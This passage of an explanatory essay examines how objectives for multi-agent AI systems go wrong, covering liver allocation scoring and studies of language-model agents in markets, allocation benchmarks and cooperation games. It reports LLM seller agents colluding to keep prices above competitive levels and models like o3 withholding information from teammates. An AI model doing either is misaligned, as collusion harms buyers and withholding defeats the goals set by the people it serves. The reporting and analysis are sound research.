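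The review therefore recommended a different objective. Keeping the old objective but extending the period to a lifetime would have required forecasts decades ahead from very little data, and would have favoured the young as strongly as the table suggests. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. The allocation policy in force from October 2025 still used the existing scheme, and statisticians were working out the effects of the recommendations in November.

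### People outside the sum

Everyone on the liver list at least has a score. Agents that sell things affect people who have none.

Suppose two agents sell the same product for rival firms. Each unit costs $2 to supply, and at a price of p dollars buyers purchase 12 − p units in total. If both agents charge $7, each sells 2.5 units and makes a profit of $12.50. A selfish agent would cut its price to $6.90, take all the customers and earn almost $25. Its rival would respond, and competition would push the price down towards $2.

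If each agent instead maximises the two firms' joint profit, neither makes the same price cut, because it would gain one agent $12.49 and cost the other $12.50. Each agent takes full account of the harm to its rival but ignores the benefit to buyers. The table measures buyers' gain as the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Price | Joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total for everyone |
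|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Of the prices in the table, 7 is the best for the two agents and the worst for buyers and sellers combined. When the price rises from 2 to 7, buyers lose $37.50, of which $25 goes to the sellers. The other $12.50 is lost to everyone because some sales no longer happen. Both the team reward and the difference reward would train rival sellers to run this cartel, and better training would bring their price closer to 7.

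*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as sellers in simulated markets where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude varied between models and with pressures such as oversight or urgent demands from a superior.

Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise its own long-run profit and saw only past prices and results. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the agents mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans. When the instructions reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but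 still above the competitive level.

A designer can't rely on selfish agents to compete. In a repeated market, an agent that cares only about its own future profit has a reason to protect the sellers' joint profit, because rivals may respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Sellers can keep prices high more easily in a simulated market with few sellers than in a real one, where new firms can enter and undercut everybody.

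Adding the buyers' gain to the objective would correct the total, but the sellers' owners have no reason to accept this, and the agents would have to estimate what buyers might have paid. Competition law instead forbids rivals to coordinate their prices. A marketplace operator can likewise hinder coordination by blocking private messages between sellers' agents and refusing to train them on a shared reward. An operator that takes a percentage of sales may be reluctant, since its income can rise with the sellers'.

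### Telling a wrong objective from a poor optimiser

A bad result may mean that the system is maximising the wrong quantity or that it is failing to maximise the right one. To find out which, the designer can take an outcome that people who know the application consider better and compare its coded total with the total the system reached. In the CleanUp game, the agents trained on proportional fairness achieved a higher total than the utilitarian agents, so the fault lay in the training. With the two sellers, a price of 4 is better for people but gives a joint profit of 16 instead of 25, so improving the search would not lead the agents to it.

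If the better outcome has a lower coded total, inaccurate estimates may still be the cause, and new measurements help to check this. Measuring the winning agents' values again would show an average of 10, not 13. For livers, statisticians can compare predicted and actual survival after transplantation in each patient group. Survival without a transplant is harder to check, because nobody sees how long a transplanted patient would have lived otherwise. The sickest patients also tended to receive livers first, which made waiting look safer than it was. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians reweighted the remaining patients to correct for this, but the resulting estimates had wide margins of error.

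Changing one input at a time can expose errors that don't show up in average accuracy, as when Attia and colleagues added a tumour to an otherwise identical patient. A designer can also ask which problems would remain if every estimate were perfect. The mistake about cancer would disappear, but the effect of the five-year limit would remain, because the older patient in the table would still gain four years within that period, while the younger one would gain two.

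Some faults are in the software rather than in the aim or the estimates. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the list of offers, and the change took eight days to remove. Checking the program's output against the written rule would catch this kind of error.

The problem with the five-year limit could be found without a test. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the proposed definition would underestimate the benefit to younger patients.

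## Language models told to allocate or act for a group

Critics could find the faults in the liver scheme because its objective was a written formula. A designer can instead tell a language model in words to divide resources well, or tell a group of models to maximise their joint revenue. No code then adds up the agents' utilities, so an observer has to infer from the models' choices what they are maximising, if anything.

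It is difficult to infer a model's allocation rule from its choices because different rules often lead to the same choice. A model that gives A and B six units of computing time each may be maximising the Nash product, or it may be splitting the time evenly without looking at the utilities. Changing the problem can help show which rule it is using. If B could use only four units, maximising the Nash product would give B four, while splitting evenly would still give B six.

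Equal outcomes are a poor guide to joint welfare. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that paired agents' payoffs were most equal when both cooperated or both refused to, but joint welfare was high only when both cooperated. Total welfare can also be high when the result is one-sided. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of two-player tests, includes the game of Chicken, where the total is often the same whether both players give way or only one does.

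### Twenty models in the role of mayor

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) tested 20 language models as allocators. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned questions, one at a time, to twelve members, which were smaller language models. The questions tested mathematics and the ability to combine facts from several sources. Shi and colleagues sorted them into 63 instances of 50 questions. Within each instance, roughly the same members did well throughout, so relying on a few members was always advantageous. The mayor could reassign a question if a member failed, and a run lasted about 100 rounds.

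The benchmark measures efficiency by return, which is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. It measures fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. The score is return times fairness, so an allocator needs some of both. Shi and colleagues also scored simple rules that need no language model:

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
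|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: members with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best score of any model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Rule: random member | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score of any model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

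(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two averages, probably because each instance had its own score.)

Sharing the tasks equally among three of the twelve members and giving the rest none would score 0.25 for fairness. The models scored between 0.415 and 0.637, which is as unequal as sharing the tasks equally among only five to eight members.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". The models' allocations were unequal, but as in the CleanUp game, inequality didn't imply a high total. Their average return was 54, compared with 34 for random assignment and 122 for the efficiency rule. A competent utilitarian allocator would have come much closer to 122. Random assignment also scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness and efficiency rules each scored higher than all 20. Grok-4 was both less fair and less efficient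 than the fairness rule.

Part of the explanation may be that some models relied too much on the information they were given at the start. Each mayor began with a table of the members' scores on general tests. The scores measured ability but not how much computing each member used, so a member with high scores could still give a poor return. The correlation between members' scores and the number of tasks they received was 0.80 when GPT-5-High was mayor and 0.56 when DeepSeek-V3-0324 was.

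Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to keep their reasoning short, but their detailed figures only partly support this. When nine models had to explain each choice in one sentence, inequality rose for eight but return rose for only five. Inequality rose sharply for Hunyuan-TurboS, while its return fell from 69 to 47.

Extra sentences in the prompt shifted the balance the other way. A threat of dismissal or a promise of a stronger position as mayor raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered return by 6 to 7. Appeals to justice or shared values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to consequences than to moral argument, but only the threat and the promise opened with a direct order to be fair, which might have had the same effect on its own.

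### Whether a task is a benefit

A deeper problem with the label "utilitarian" is that return isn't a sum of the members' utilities. Under the prompt, a member receives a commission for each task, whether or not it succeeds. If members value only their commissions, every assignment adds the same amount to their total utility whoever gets it, so a utilitarian mayor has no reason to favour the ablest. If extra income matters less to members who have already earned more, that mayor would spread the tasks evenly. Failures would also raise total utility, because another member then gets paid to try again.

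Return measures how many correct answers the town gets per unit of computing cost. Pursuing it is utilitarian only if the answers help people more than the lost commissions harm the members. Even then, a higher return may not be a better result, since ten correct answers at a cost of 0.1 have a higher return than 45 at a cost of 1.

Treating each task a member receives as a gain in welfare makes sense in a town where work is scarce and paid. In most software systems, a task uses an agent's processing time, and the agent's owner may prefer to avoid it. In that case, the same figures would mean that a few members were overworked and several were idle. The members in the benchmark neither gained nor lost from receiving tasks, because Shi and colleagues had computed their answers in advance.

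The prompt asked the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the model received the Gini coefficient after every assignment, so its behaviour was not strictly a default. The results show how models balance fairness and efficiency when they have not been told how much of one to give up for the other.

All 20 models date from March to September 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later ones. Studies of other allocation tasks have mixed results. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods between people, and showed the models how much each person valued each good. This is a cleaner test, because the total is a real sum of utilities. In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

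| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 |
| Best for the worse-off | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 |
| Equal utilities | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 |

Models that were not told to be fair persistently chose the allocation with the largest total utility. When asked for the fairest division, they rarely equalised utilities, although people often do. In some problems, they discarded a good that nobody valued much to prevent envy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured equality when they could choose from a menu of allocations. The values an observer infers can therefore depend on whether a model has to construct an answer or select one.

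*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader set of models that judged allocations as participants. These models preferred stricter fairness constraints than people did, but were also more self-interested and sensitive to how the information was framed. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general utilitarian leaning, although judging one's own share is a different task from dividing goods among others.

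### Maximising revenue when helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to "Maximize the system's overall revenue." Each agent held different pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. An agent lost nothing by sharing a piece and kept its own copy. Agents that always asked for what they needed, shared when asked and submitted finished work at once would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

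The eight models tested reached between 6% and 79% of that number, and stronger models didn't do reliably better. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit work. When the system made the requests and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15%, so the main problem was that it didn't share information.

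The evidence that models withheld information deliberately is less clear. Yadav and colleagues found explicit decisions to withhold in the agents' private notes, but accept that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. Automating the requests may also have changed how agents behaved, because it cut o3-mini's result from 50% to 17% even though the model had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version.

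A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that handled the task badly. Telling the models to maximise the total was not enough for either kind.

### From one word to a strategy

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups by having models write strategies in advance. A model received the rules of a game and a request for a type of strategy, such as "altruistic" or "selfish". It described the strategy in words and then translated it into code, which people could inspect before using it. Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran them in groups of up to 256.

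They measured welfare as the total payoff. In one of the three games, every player receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 in any case. In a group of 64, the totals per round are:

| Contributors | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 31 | 33 |
| 32 | 160 |
| 64 | 128 |

The total is highest when exactly half contribute, but strategies with a collective instruction contributed too often. Groups did best when only about half their members had such an instruction.

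The wording probably accounts for some of this. Willis and colleagues used four words for the collective attitude: altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial. An altruist in the everyday sense cares more about others than about itself, like Hogg and Jennings's selfless agent, and so has a reason to contribute even when the threshold is already sure to be met. An agent that maximises the total would stop at the threshold. The word "collective" is closer to that aim, and for every model and game it produced strategies nearer to the selfish ones than the other three words did. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the "collective" strategies were closer to the selfish ones than to those produced by the other three words. A designer who swaps one of these words for another may be changing the objective.

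Many of the strategies in Willis and colleagues' study cooperated only if enough other players had cooperated in the previous round. The study didn't vary the stakes. In a game where contributions are doubled and shared equally, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies dropped sharply once the share of strategies given a collective instruction fell to around 40%. Gemini's strategies kept welfare fairly high in that game even when all of them were selfish, but large groups of them did badly with the shared resource.

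The last experiment let 512 simulated users copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of four, welfare reached 57% to 91% on the same scale. As with partial adoption on roads, the risk is that owners of cooperative agents will switch them back to selfish behaviour. *CoopEval* (2026) found that models with selfish goals never cooperated in plain social dilemmas, but that adding mechanisms to support cooperation raised both cooperation and collective welfare.

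### Contributing whatever the risk

Cooperation isn't always good for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) uses a game that makes this easy to test. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a known probability that a disaster destroys it all.

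| Risk of disaster | Expected total if nobody contributes | Total if everyone contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 216 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 120 |

For risk-neutral players, who value a gamble at its average payout, the total is highest with no contributions when the risk is below one half, and with a pool of exactly 120 when the risk is above it. This threshold is lower for risk-averse players. For example, if utility were the square root of the money kept, contributing 20 each would be better than contributing nothing once the risk exceeded about 0.29.

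Huynh and colleagues tested groups of six copies of the same model. Four of the five models contributed about 20 per player at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing then helps nobody. The basic prompt said that the group must reach the target but didn't state the player's goal. A second version used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final cash mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

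| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Own cash, no risk | Own cash, risk 0.1 | Own cash, risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a stated goal, most models distinguished no risk from some risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to the full share at high risk. Strong caution could explain why contributions stayed flat across positive risks, but not why models contributed at zero risk. Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain the results either, because three of the models mostly identified which plan paid more at each risk level when asked separately, yet still contributed the same amount. Huynh and colleagues didn't test an instruction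 to maximise the group's payoff, so a model with that goal might respond better to the stakes.

The models reacted more to other players than to the risk. When partners were scripted to always contribute the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, and risk explained at most 5%. These reactions often wasted money. Every model paid something even when its partners contributed nothing and the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying large amounts after the outcome was certain.

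An exact even split also often failed in mixed groups. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute 2 per round and then nothing in the last one. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B did so in only 11 of 30 games. When a group misses the target by a single payment, its players have already spent nearly half their money and may lose the rest.

Other experiments also find that agents' behaviour depends heavily on the other agents around them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents built on fifteen models divided points between two arbitrarily named groups, and largely did what they had seen their own group do. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), giving one agent more power than the others worsened the results of common-resource games by 29% to 87%, depending on the game and the measure.

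### Two models debate a hospital's resources

A designer who doubts a single model's values might use several models, hoping they will correct one another. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this in 600 simulated debates about hospital triage, using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Two agents had three rounds to propose how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent could consult texts on an ethical theory, such as John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. In half the debates the other agent had no such guidance, and in the other half it was told to favour patients by race, age, sex and wealth.

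The utilitarian measure multiplied each patient's chance of survival by the share of their needs met, and added up the results. On this measure, the agent with utilitarian texts scored 5.17, while an agent with texts on prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, scored 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in prioritarian bias.

Two features of the study's design may also explain the result. The measure counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount, so one unit of medicine scores as much as a full course. This rewards an agent that spreads supplies thinly, as a concern for the worse off may encourage. In the published example, the utilitarian agent also searched its texts for terms such as "maximin" and "worst-off protection", which belong to rival theories.

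Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer allocation than either agent would reach alone. Their averages don't establish this, because they cover each agent separately and include no first-round scores for comparison. A biased partner also seems to have lowered the other agent's score. An agent given texts by Rawls met an average of 67% of the worst-served patient's needs when its partner was neutral, but 59% when its partner was biased.

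In the published example, the debate made the allocation worse. The hospital had 45 units of one medicine, and the agents' final proposals used 50 and 53. The worst-served patient had half of their needs met in the first agent's opening proposal and a quarter at the end. Adding up the units of that medicine would have been enough to reject both final proposals, so a designer who lets models debate should have an ordinary program check the limits after every round.
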